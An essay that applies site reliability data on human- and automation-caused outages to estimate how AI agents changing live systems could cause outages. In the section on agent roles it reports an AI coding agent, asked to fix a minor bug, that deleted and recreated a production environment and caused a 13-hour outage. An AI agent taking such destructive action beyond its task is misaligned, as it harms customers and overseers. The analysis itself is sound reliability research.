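# What Site Reliability Data on Human-Caused Outages Predicts About Outages Caused by AI Agents

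## How a change becomes an outage, and where an AI agent can come in

In site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineers keep online services working and write programs to do what system administrators once did by hand. Google named the practice and made it popular. Its founder there started in 2003 with a team of seven engineers, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on the subject. *Introduction* also states that most outages follow some kind of change, such as a new setting, a new feature or a new pattern of user traffic, and everything below depends on that observation.

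An outage is a period in which a service fails its users in whole or in part. Partial failure is the usual case for a large service, because some of its machines are nearly always working somewhere. For that reason Google's *Embracing Risk* measures availability as the share of requests that succeed: a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims for 99.99% may fail 250 of them. An incident is any event that needs an urgent response, and an outage is one kind. (A shutdown for maintenance that the company has announced in advance is not an incident, as Sachto, Walcer and Yang (2022) point out in *Anatomy of an Incident*, since nobody has to rush to do anything about it.)

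For most of these services' history, changes were made by people or by scripts that people had written. AI agents now make some of them. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands or editing settings. How well records of people's changes can predict the effects of agents' changes depends partly on the stage at which the agent gets involved, so this section follows one change from beginning to end.

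### The life of one change

For example, an online shop's checkout service might query a second service to check that an item is in stock before confirming an order. It waits up to one second for a reply, a limit called the timeout. An engineer decides that this keeps customers waiting too long and lowers the timeout to 200 milliseconds. This is a configuration change, which alters the software's settings but not its code.

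AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes the standard method Amazon's cloud division uses to choose a timeout. Engineers decide what share of healthy requests they will accept cutting off by mistake, for example 0.1%, and then set the timeout to the response time that 99.9% of requests stay within. The shop's engineer uses this method, but with figures from a quiet morning.

The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before anyone merges it into the shared files. A colleague reads it and sees one valid number replaced by another, with nothing to show how the stock service behaves in the evening. The automated tests then pass because the stock service in the test environment has no customers and answers in a few milliseconds. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that test environments are never identical to the live system and that some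 defects appear only under real traffic.

This is why companies use canary releases, in which they give a change to a small share of users or machines first and compare them with the rest. In Google's example, a defective version that fails 20% of the requests it handles causes only 1% of all requests to fail when it is released to 5% of traffic. The shop's canary runs for an hour before noon and finds nothing wrong. Google warns that performance defects typically show only under heavy load. The canary would have missed this problem at any hour, though, because with only one machine in twenty on the new setting, checkout could not have sent enough extra traffic to strain the stock service.

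The full release goes out in the afternoon. At six o'clock orders pick up and the stock service slows to 250 milliseconds, as it does every evening. Nobody noticed this under the old limit, but now most of checkout's requests time out at 200 milliseconds and checkout sends them again. Each retry adds work to the stock service and slows it further. AWS lists this as a risk of low timeouts, since a small delay can become a complete outage when clients start retrying every request. Retries also multiply across layers. If five services call one another in a chain and each tries three times, one customer's click can turn into 3⁵ = 243 queries to the database at the bottom.

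Timeouts can go wrong in ways that a reviewer would struggle to see. An Amazon engineer found that a timeout of about 20 milliseconds was causing a small number of failures, only right after deployments. The timeout included the time needed to set up a new secure connection, which alone took longer than 20 milliseconds. Servers that had been running for a while already had a connection, so the setting looked fine on them.

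The shop's monitoring software detects the jump in errors and pages the engineer on call. Detection is quick because nearly everything is failing. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes a fault that is harder to detect, such as one that affects only users whose names contain an apostrophe. Such a fault hardly changes the overall error rate until most machines run the new version.

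The engineer on call now rolls back the change, which returns the system to its earlier state. Hilton writes that Google's teams roll back before they investigate, because a patch written in a hurry often fails to fix the problem or adds a new one. For the shop, rollback means restoring one number. Rollback is harder when a release has also changed the structure of a database, because the old program has never run against the new structure. Restoring the old setting may also not bring immediate relief, because AWS notes that retries can keep the load high long after the original fault is gone.

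A similar real outage occurred on 13 January 2026. GitHub (2026) reported that a configuration error introduced during a model update had triggered a 46-minute outage of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. On average, 18% of requests failed, with a peak of 100%. Engineers rolled the change back, but full recovery took longer because an outside supplier was also having problems.

Afterwards the team writes a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and what the team will change, by convention without blaming individuals.

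### Triggers and contributing factors

The postmortem has to distinguish the trigger from the contributing factors, though people often call both the "cause". The trigger is the event that set off the outage, here the release of the new timeout. A contributing factor is a condition without which the outage would not have happened or would have been smaller. The shop had several: checkout did not limit its retries, the stock service had little spare capacity in the evening, and the canary ran at a quiet hour. In Google's *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer, who leads incident management at Google, compares a contributing factor to gas that can leak into a house for hours without harm, and the trigger to somebody flipping the light switch that ignites it.

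GitHub's outage of 6 August 2026 shows that a change can trigger an outage without being faulty. GitHub (2026) reports that the trigger was a routine deployment, meaning the installation of a new version on live machines. The new version had nothing wrong with it, and the engineers rolled it back to make sure. But replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, which shifted traffic to other sites that were already close to their limits. A dormant bug in the way the system assigned jobs then slowed the recovery. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

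GitHub later wrote that neither this outage nor another that month "was caused by a code or configuration change" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *GitHub Outage*). That fairly describes the fault, which was a shortage of capacity. But a deployment triggered this outage, so it would count as a deployment in a list of triggers. Google's postmortem template avoids this confusion by listing the fault and the trigger separately, as Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* explains. The difference will matter for agents, because an agent that started that deployment would have triggered the outage without making any mistake in the software it released.

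### Three roles for an agent

An agent could have contributed to the shop's outage in three ways. It could have written the line that sets the timeout to 200 milliseconds, for a person to release. It could have told the engineer, when asked, that 200 milliseconds was safe. Or it could have connected to the live system and set the value itself. The timeout and the outage would be the same in each case, but in the first two a person would have had a chance to stop the change before it reached customers.

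*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) relays a case in which a language model, while moving a block of code from one file to another, changed "break", which exits a loop, to "continue", which skips to the loop's next pass. As a result, an error-logging routine never ended, and the system crashed.

Amazon's online store had several outages in early 2026. Amazon said one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

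The best-known example of an agent acting on a live system also comes from Amazon. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* relays the *Financial Times*'s report that engineers asked Kiro, an AI coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the tool's environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributed it to human error.

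Only this last role produces an agent-executed change, meaning a change to a live system that an agent itself carried out. When an agent writes or advises on a change, a person still decides whether to release it, and it can go through the same review, tests and canary as any other change. When an agent has direct access, the only checks on its changes are those that its tools and permissions enforce. An agent that reviews pull requests is advising if a person reads its approval and then releases the change, but if the agent merges the change and automation releases it to users without a person stepping in, the agent has in effect executed it.

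Much reporting mixes the three roles. An internal Amazon document about the store's outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting where the document was to be discussed, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. "Assisted" could cover any of the three roles, yet Grant Harvey's (2026) headline, *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*, presents AI as the author. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and says Amazon's cloud services also failed. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Amazon maintains that one incident involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud services were not affected. The company has an obvious interest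 in minimising AI's role, but the leaked phrase does not establish that AI wrote the code or that the cloud services failed, and a tally based on headlines would misclassify these outages.

### Four factors of expected harm

Knowing an agent's role does not settle how much damage its changes will do. For that it helps to break the harm into parts:

expected harm = number of changes × chance that a change fails × blast radius × time to repair

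Blast radius is how much of a system, and how many users, one failure can affect. The formula adapts one that Google's engineers use to rank risks for customers. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown calculates the expected yearly loss from a risk by adding the time to detect it and the time to repair it, then multiplying the sum by how often it occurs in a year and the percentage of users affected. The adaptation splits "how often" into the number of changes and the chance that each one fails, and it includes detection in the time to repair.

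Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 2% of them fail, which gives 20 failures. Each affects 10% of users on average and lasts 30 minutes. The expected harm is 20 × 0.1 × 30 = 60 minutes, equivalent to an hour-long outage for all users. A 99.99% availability target allows 52.56 minutes a year, so this team would miss it. If agents double the number of changes, the expected harm doubles to 120 minutes at the same failure rate, but stays at 60 minutes if the failure rate halves.

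Using averages in the formula can give a badly wrong total, because failures that affect more users may also last longer. Suppose that 19 of the 20 failures each reach 1% of users for 10 minutes and the last reaches everybody for 10 hours. Multiplying the average reach (5.95%) by the average length (39.5 minutes) and by 20 gives about 47 minutes, but the true total is about 602. Applying the formula to each kind of failure separately and adding up the results avoids this error. Brown applies it to one risk at a time, but warns against reading precision into the output and asks only that the estimates of frequency and duration be right to within a factor of about ten. The formula measures only lost service, so leaked private data and data that nobody can restore have to be assessed separately.

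Companies already track most of these quantities. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, by Nathen Harvey, lists five measures defined by DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software. Three correspond to factors in the formula: how often a team deploys, what share of deployments need immediate repair, and how long recovery takes. The second is the change failure rate, which DORA now calls the "change fail rate". None of the five covers blast radius, so a study that relies on them can fail to distinguish a fault that affected 1% of users from one that affected everyone.

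Agents could raise or lower each factor separately. An agent that drafts a day's work in minutes could multiply the number of changes. It could also reduce the number by combining a week's work into one large change, but each change would then probably be riskier, since small changes are easier to understand and recover from.

An agent might lower the chance of failure because it does not get tired. Google argues for automating releases partly because people tire and stop paying attention to repetitive work, and an agent could read months of evening response times before changing the shop's timeout. Or it might raise the chance of failure because it lacks knowledge that the team shares but has never written down.

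The blast radius of a change depends less on the quality of the change than on the permissions of whoever makes it and on whether it goes out in stages. An agent confined to a test copy of the shop cannot hurt a customer, but the same agent with an administrator's credentials can affect every customer at once with a single command.

Sachto and colleagues report that outages at Google last at least 20 to 30 minutes once a human has to get involved. An agent that watched the error rate and restored the old timeout by itself could easily repair the outage faster. But if agents had made forty other changes in the same hour, the engineer on call would first have to work out which one to undo. If one of those changes had deleted something, there might be no earlier state to restore.

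## What collections of outage reports show about causes

The best-known figures on what triggers outages come from Google, which sorted a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 by trigger. Binary pushes (releases of a new version of a program) triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration pushes triggered 31%. The other triggers were changes in user behaviour (9%), processing pipelines (6%), service provider changes, declining performance and capacity management (5% each), and hardware (2%). Google calls these its top eight triggers, but the percentages add up to 100, so they are shares among those eight. If Google left out rarer triggers, each trigger's share of all the outages is slightly lower.

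The 2% for hardware leaves out most hardware faults. Large services keep spare machines that take over when one fails, so most of these faults never become outages and nobody writes a postmortem about them. Spares may not help with a faulty release, because it can reach them too. The table therefore shows only the events that got past Google's defences, and a company with weaker defences against hardware faults would probably have a higher percentage for hardware.

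Google's companion table sorts outages by root cause, which is closer to the fault than to the trigger. Software accounts for 41.35% of outages, failures in the development process for 20.23%, complex system behaviour for 16.90%, deployment planning for 6.74% and network failure for 2.75%. These add up to about 88%, so Google left the smaller categories out of this table. The tables do not show which root causes went with which triggers, so the share of binary pushes that contained a bug is unknown. Others were presumably sound but exposed a weakness elsewhere, as GitHub's deployment of August 2026 did.

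Google's network engineers found a similar pattern. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed all 103 postmortems on failures in Google's networks over two years. In nearly 70 of them, a "management operation", such as a router upgrade or a software rollout, was in progress on the equipment that failed. The operation did not necessarily trigger the failure, and the paper notes that it was not always the root cause. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) attributes at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 to such operations.

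### Does configuration cause most major outages?

In Google's table, code and configuration changes together account for 68% of major outages. Configuration changes alone account for 31%, less than binary pushes, so the table doesn't support the common summary that most major outages come from configuration changes.

Four other collections can serve as a check. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) presents its figures in a talk of the same name. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the Microsoft services that run AI models for customers. These failures of AI services are different from outages caused by AI agents. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten,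 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, sorts 258 of Google's public incident reports. For *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) built a public collection of failure data and sorted by hand the reports that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud published in 2020.

| Collection | Incidents sorted | Largest category | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: triggers, 2010–2017 | thousands | binary push, 37% | 31% |
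| Satarin: Microsoft Teams | 152 | code bugs, 27.0% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues: Microsoft's AI services | not disclosed | infrastructure, 27.2% | 24.5% |
| Bunschoten: Google's public reports | 258 | overload, 22.1% | 17.1% |
| Talluri and colleagues: Azure and Google Cloud, 2020 | about 136 | configuration | largest category |

Configuration is the leading cause only in the Cloud Uptime Archive. It leads by a wide margin there among outages that hit several regions at once, possibly because one setting often applies across a whole service. Among outages in a single region, overload, failing machines and network errors were also leading causes. The claim therefore has some support if "major" means widespread, but little if it means severe, since configuration accounts for at most a quarter of the incidents in either Microsoft collection, and both contain only severe incidents.

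Good tools can also keep the figure for configuration low. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied 112 severe Azure incidents caused by software bugs between March and September 2018, about 40% of all severe incidents in that period. They found few mistakes in configuration files, although studies elsewhere had reported many, and credited Microsoft's tools with catching most such errors before release.

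The collections also sort outages in different ways. Google's 31% is a share of triggers, while the Microsoft researchers mostly sorted by fault. In the Azure study, 21% of the bugs involved two components built on different assumptions about the format of data. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when it found nothing might start returning a "not found" error, which breaks the programs that call it. That outage counts as a software bug in Microsoft's scheme but would count as a binary push in Google's table of triggers. At Microsoft Teams, code bugs, deployment errors and configuration bugs add up to 52.7%, but this is not comparable with Google's 68%, because a code bug can have no effect for months until something else triggers it.

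Bunschoten also compared repair times, which differed little between fault types for a typical incident. Median repair times ranged from 3.4 to 5.8 hours across the categories. The means ranged from 13.5 to 69.8 hours because a few incidents lasted for weeks. Code defects took 54.0 hours on average and configuration errors 21.9, but the median was slightly shorter for code (3.5 hours against 4.1). Removing the longest incident cuts the average for code to 34.6 hours. Incompatible software versions had the highest average, but that category contains only ten incidents.

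### Outages that nobody explained

All of these percentages exclude the many outages without a stated cause. In the Cloud Uptime Archive, 122 of the 267 Azure and Google Cloud reports (about 46%) had no stated cause, and another nine lacked other details, which leaves about 136. Talluri and colleagues excluded Amazon's AWS altogether because it had named a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

Gaps this large could change the result. For example, if configuration errors explained 70 of the 136 usable reports, their share of all 267 outages could be anywhere from 26% (if none of the 122 unexplained outages involved configuration) to 72% (if all of them did).

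The other collections have the same problem. Bunschoten started with 979 reports and kept the 258 that contained the phrase "root cause". The Microsoft Teams researchers dropped about 35% of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete. Sometimes the company does not know the cause either. *Incidents* (2019), by the engineer Subbu Allamaraju, describes an analysis of several hundred incidents at one large company. More than 40% ended on their own while people were still investigating, and these did not get a postmortem.

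The unexplained outages probably differ from the explained ones. If rolling back a change ends an outage, the engineers have very likely found the trigger, whereas an overload that passes by itself may leave no clue. This would inflate the share of outages attributed to changes. Bunschoten also warns that a company may leave out the details of an embarrassing mistake, which would lower that share. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

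### How the sorting affects the result

Allamaraju analyzed two sets of incidents and got very different results. In the first set, of just over 100 critical incidents, over two-thirds were preceded by a change. In the later and larger set, changes triggered only about a third of the impact on customers. The samples differed, and the first figure counts incidents while the second measures impact. The first criterion was also easier to meet, because the company made a few thousand changes every working day and some change will have preceded almost any incident.

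Even careful researchers have to use judgement when they assign a cause to an outage. When a network link failed during planned maintenance that spare capacity should have made safe, Govindan and colleagues attributed the outage to the link failure, though another team could reasonably have attributed it to the maintenance.

Researchers can test for such differences by having two people sort the same reports and calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chen and colleagues report 0.930 for root causes, but this somewhat overstates their agreement because it comes from the best of several rounds of sorting. Bunschoten sorted 50 reports alone and had a language model sort the other 208. One label he gave the model described a code bug but added that it "could also be a rollout", which mixes the fault with the trigger.

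The newest public collection is Tran, Ha and colleagues' *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), with 950 reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Two people marked the summary, root cause and repair in each report. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 to 0.91 for Azure and the two Google services but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian, so how clearly a company writes affects how reliably its reports can be sorted. Tran and colleagues built the collection to test how well language models diagnose incidents, and they do not count the causes. Any such count would have to allow for Atlassian supplying 429 of the 950 reports.

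The timing of failures provides evidence about their causes that does not depend on anyone's explanation. Talluri and colleagues found that web and cloud services fail more often on weekdays. They infer that releases are responsible, reasoning that hardware and usage change little within a week. But their own data cast doubt on the claim about usage, because two Minecraft servers failed more often towards the weekend, which they attribute to more people playing then. The weekday pattern is consistent with releases being the main trigger, but also with heavier traffic during working hours.

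### Why a share of outages is not a risk per change

Suppose all these problems were solved and a company knew that changes had triggered 68 of its 100 outages last year. If its staff had made 100,000 changes, about one in 1,470 triggered an outage. If they had made 10,000, about one in 147 did. The risk per change is ten times higher in the second case, but in both cases the company would report that changes triggered 68% of its outages.

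The relationship is:

share = (changes × risk per change) ÷ (changes × risk per change + other outages)

The share of outages caused by changes also depends on how many outages have other causes. If the company cut the other 32 outages to 8 by buying more spare capacity, the share caused by changes would rise from 68% to 89%, even though changes would be as safe as before.

Calculating the risk per change from the share of outages requires the number of changes, which Google's table does not include. Govindan and colleagues report 58 management operations in a typical week on Google's networks, or about 6,000 over two years. Dividing the nearly 70 failures by 6,000 gives a risk of 1.2% per operation, but they warn against this calculation. Google writes a postmortem only for the first failure of each kind, so the 70 leaves out repeats, and the 58 leaves out some automated operations. The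 true risk could be higher or lower.

Financial companies have better records. *Learning from Change* (2026) uses the tickets for about 175,000 changes that one company in a regulated industry made between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of the changes led to an incident in the top two of five priority levels. The researchers linked a change to an incident only if somebody named it as the cause in the incident's ticket, so they missed links that staff did not notice or record.

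Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed changes at a sample of firms and found that failed changes accounted for a quarter of high-severity incidents. According to Out-Law News, the review covered more than a million changes in 2019. Of these, 1.6% resulted in an incident, and 14% of the incidents affected customers. If each incident came from a single change, about one change in 450 affected customers. The shares, a quarter at these firms and two-thirds at Google, don't show whether the financial firms made safer changes, because Google's risk per change is unknown.

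The risk can also fall sharply while the share stays high. Liu, Scott and colleagues counted incidents in which an operation triggered the loss of at least 5% of a data-centre network's traffic for at least five minutes. They divided the count by the number of switches because Google performs more operations when it has more equipment. This rate more than doubled from 2018 to 2019, but in 2022 it was 73% below the 2018 level. In the meantime, Google had introduced a system that restricts how fast and how widely operations can proceed. The 58% share that they attribute to operations covers the whole period since 2018, so it doesn't show this improvement.

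### What this allows one to predict about agents

The same arithmetic applies when agents make some of the changes. Suppose agents' changes triggered 20 of the 68 outages and people's changes triggered the other 48. If agents made half of the 100,000 changes, 0.04% of their changes triggered an outage, compared with 0.096% of people's, so agents' changes were less than half as risky. If agents made only 10,000 of the changes, the rates are 0.2% for agents and 0.053% for people, so agents' changes were nearly four times as risky. Even a complete list of the outages that agents caused is not enough to tell these cases apart.

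The share of outages triggered by changes could rise even if agents' changes were no riskier than people's. If agents doubled the number of changes and the risk per change stayed the same, the 68 change-triggered outages in every 100 would become 136, while the other 32 would stay the same. The change-triggered share would rise from 68% to 81%.

Even with both numbers, a comparison can be misleading if agents and people make different kinds of changes. In the FCA's review, 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, more than twice the overall rate. A company that gave its agents only routine work would probably find that their changes failed less often than people's, even if the agents were no better than people at routine work.

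The collections support the prediction that some of the agents' releases will trigger outages without containing any fault. At Google, complex system behaviour and deployment planning were together the root cause of almost 24% of outages, and better code would not remove those weaknesses. More tentatively, agents with permission to change settings across several regions could cause unusually widespread outages, since configuration errors are the main cause of multi-region outages in the Cloud Uptime Archive.

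Some of the outages will also be hard to trace. Bunschoten judged that 33 of the 44 incidents from configuration errors began soon after the error. In the other 11, the error was older or the report did not make the timing clear. The longer the delay between an error and the outage, the more changes engineers have to search through, and agents could add many more.

These records cannot show how often an agent's change will fail. Most of the outages happened before companies let agents change live systems, and the researchers did not sort them by who or what made the change. *Incidents* puts automated releases and manual changes in one category, so readers cannot separate outages caused by people from those caused by ordinary automation. Chen and colleagues have a category for operation errors, such as using expired credentials, and describe these as typically human. If an agent used expired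 credentials, the researchers would have to decide whether that belongs in the same category.

Public reports often don't show whether a person or a program made the change that caused an outage. In a CloudIR-Bench report on Gmail delays on 27 April 2022, Google explained that its engineers often make configuration changes to improve performance and that one of these had affected how Gmail manages traffic. Google did not say whether an engineer chose the new setting or a program calculated it. If a company describes an agent's change in the same way, a count of agent-caused outages based on public reports will miss it. Internal change tickets like those in *Learning from Change* could show both the outages agents caused and the number of changes they made, but only if agents work under their own accounts rather than those of the engineers who started them.

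## Outages set off by automation before AI agents

Conventional automation, meaning programs that follow rules written in advance, has been changing live systems for decades. It may be a better precedent for AI agents than human operators are because, like an agent, it can act on thousands of machines in minutes, repeat one mistake everywhere and hold wider permissions than its task needs. Collections of outage reports rarely separate outages caused by automation from those caused by people, so the comparison has to start from individual cases.

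### Google's disk-erasing automation

*Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's SRE book, describes an outage that began with a routine test. Google was about to close a small server installation, and the test sent two requests in a row to the program that closes such sites. The first attempt failed. On the second, the program received an empty response where it expected details of a rack of machines, and passed it to the machine database as a filter. An empty filter excludes nothing, so the database marked the machines at every small installation worldwide for disk erasure.

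The engineers on call first saw one site go down and moved its traffic elsewhere, as their procedure required. When alerts then arrived from all over the world, the engineers switched off all the team's automation. Within an hour they had diverted all the traffic to Google's large installations, which were unaffected because Google manages them differently. Users noticed slower responses at most.

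Rebuilding took much longer. Most of the capacity was back within three days, and the last machines took another month or two. The installation system could not set up thousands of machines at once, partly because a defect limited each of its worker machines to two setup tasks. The installation files also had the lowest network priority, so transfers failed and machines froze or kept rebooting.

The program ran without a sanity check on its commands. A rule that rejected empty filters would have prevented the outage, and a cap on how many machines one request could erase would have kept it small.

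Google describes a similar mistake in another chapter. Engineers had left the first disk of each machine in a large database cluster unused to reduce delays. A year later, a program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage set up, and it wiped the whole cluster. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere. The program's assumption was reasonable for most machines, but it did not account for this exception, which the people who had set up the cluster knew about.

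People can cause equally widespread damage. *Emergency Response* also describes an engineer who sent a configuration change to all of Google's systems on a Friday, causing nearly every public-facing service to crash and restart repeatedly. The engineer reversed the change within five minutes, and most services soon recovered. Google credits part of this to luck, because the engineer happened to be reading the company's chat channels and saw complaints begin right after the change.

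Both mistakes spread worldwide, but a setting is easier to restore than an erased disk. The engineer was also still around to connect the complaints with the change. An agent that ends its session as soon as a change goes through would miss such complaints unless its designers made it keep watching for them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) began when two copies of one program interfered with each other. The summary does not list a change made by a person as the trigger.

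DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where DynamoDB's traffic should go. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, two of the copies (here called A and B) acted in this order:

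1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied the newest.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that A had just put in force.

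DynamoDB's main address in the region now pointed to no servers. Deleting the active plan had also left every Enactor unable to apply another, so people had to repair the system by hand. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first.

The engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours because other automation had trouble recovering. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, had lost its registrations for many of its physical machines. It tried to renew them all at once, but the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Almost two hours passed before engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queue.

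Later that morning, automated health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty, and a failover system took some of it out of service. Engineers stopped these errors by turning off automatic failover. Aviation has seen similar problems. Woods (2025) re-analyzes eighteen incidents and accidents in which automated systems could interfere with the flight crew's work.

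The Enactors had neither a second check just before writing nor a rule against deleting a plan in use. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* presents the outage as a warning about AI agents that make decisions on their own. The closest parallel is the delay between checking a system's state and acting on it. An agent may check a system, spend several minutes deciding what to do, and then act on outdated information. Two agents could undo each other's work this way even if each had passed every test when running alone.

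### Automation that spreads a bad change

In two other outages of 2025, automation spread a fault that had started elsewhere. One was at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to build a file that helped identify bots. After the change, the query also returned a second set of tables, which filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 set in the software that read it, and the software failed.

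Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, and this time the fault spread just as fast. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so each run could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept failing and recovering. This confused the engineers, who suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

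Cloudflare's engineers needed just over two hours from the first errors to become confident that the file was responsible, and nearly another hour to replace it with an older version. The last services recovered at 17:06, more than five and a half hours after the first errors. Cloudflare had trusted the file without validating it because its own systems produced it. Afterwards, the company set out to check such files as strictly as anything a customer submits, and planned more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network.

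Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 spread even faster. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had released new code for Service Control, a system that checks quotas, one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, so the gradual release never tested it. Then a person or an automated process added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

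Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, as Ventrata (2025), a Google Cloud customer, relayed on its status page. Within 40 minutes they had deployed a switch to disable the faulty part, according to Cyber Security News. Recovery then slowed because the restarting programs all queried the database at once and overloaded it. The programs lacked a remedy listed by BestHub, which makes each program wait for a random and growing interval before retrying.

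Google said the code lacked a way to handle the blank fields and a feature flag, which lets engineers switch on new code for a few projects at a time. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

The quoted passages do not show whether a person or a program added the policy, but the database would have copied it just as fast either way. Cloudflare's file would have spread the same way no matter who had changed the permissions. In cases like these, an agent's mistake would do no more damage than a person's identical mistake.

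### How often people had to step in

Four well-known outages cannot show how automation usually behaves in an incident. The best attempt to count the roles it plays is Nash's (2024) *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*. Nash heads the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 reports on software incidents. She searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-healing", found 459 reports and narrowed these to 189. For each one, she recorded whether automation detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it.

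People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents that involved automation, or about 142 if that percentage covers all 189. Nash concludes that automation plays several roles in incidents and can unexpectedly make them worse.

The 75% is not a failure rate for automation, because companies seldom publish a report when a program fixes a fault before anyone notices. Suppose automation handles 1,000 faults and repairs 980 of them unnoticed. The other 20 lead to reports, and people have to step in for 15 of those. People would then have stepped in for 75% of the reported faults but only 1.5% of all faults.

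Such a count can miss many successes. Switching one of Google's advertising databases to a backup used to take people 30 to 90 minutes. Google wrote a program that did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and the failure of a single database no longer paged anyone.

Nash presented the study in October 2024, before agents were making many changes to live systems, so it describes conventional automation. It can serve as a baseline if someone sorts reports on agents the same way.

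### Why taking over is so hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits struggle when they have to take over from automation. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must now also watch the automation and step in when it fails. The leftover tasks are often ones that nobody could work out how to automate, so the operator is left with the hardest part of the old job.

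Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. Operators tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have had less practice. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken by an alert can't do this before taking over.

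Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. If a company uses a computer because it can process more factors than a person can, and do it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

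Written procedures help only with problems that somebody foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover a problem. AWS's engineers had no instructions to follow when EC2 could not renew its registrations. Bainbridge's remedies include regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators and automation that fails obviously. Cloudflare's network kept recovering by itself, which made its failure less obvious.

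*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper with no data on software. Google accepts its main point, that operators lose practice and understanding of the system, but replies that many of its services could not survive without automation. The two positions are compatible. Suppose a service has 100 faults a year and people need 30 minutes to repair each one, or 3,000 minutes in total. Automation might repair 98 of them in a minute each and leave two that take people ten hours each. The total falls to 1,298 minutes, even though the worst outages are twenty times as long as before.

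Agents could shift the balance in the same way and take over some of the diagnosis that used to keep engineers in practice. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed applies Bainbridge's argument to AI and contends that relying on it too heavily can double recovery times. His evidence is stories of real incidents, which can show that this happens but not how often.

### Which precedent fits agents

Of the four factors of expected harm, conventional automation is a good precedent for blast radius and time to repair. Agents that work quickly with wide permissions will need the safeguards that were missing in these outages, such as limits on how much one command can affect and a fresh check just before acting. When agents fail, the people who take over will face the difficulties that Bainbridge described.

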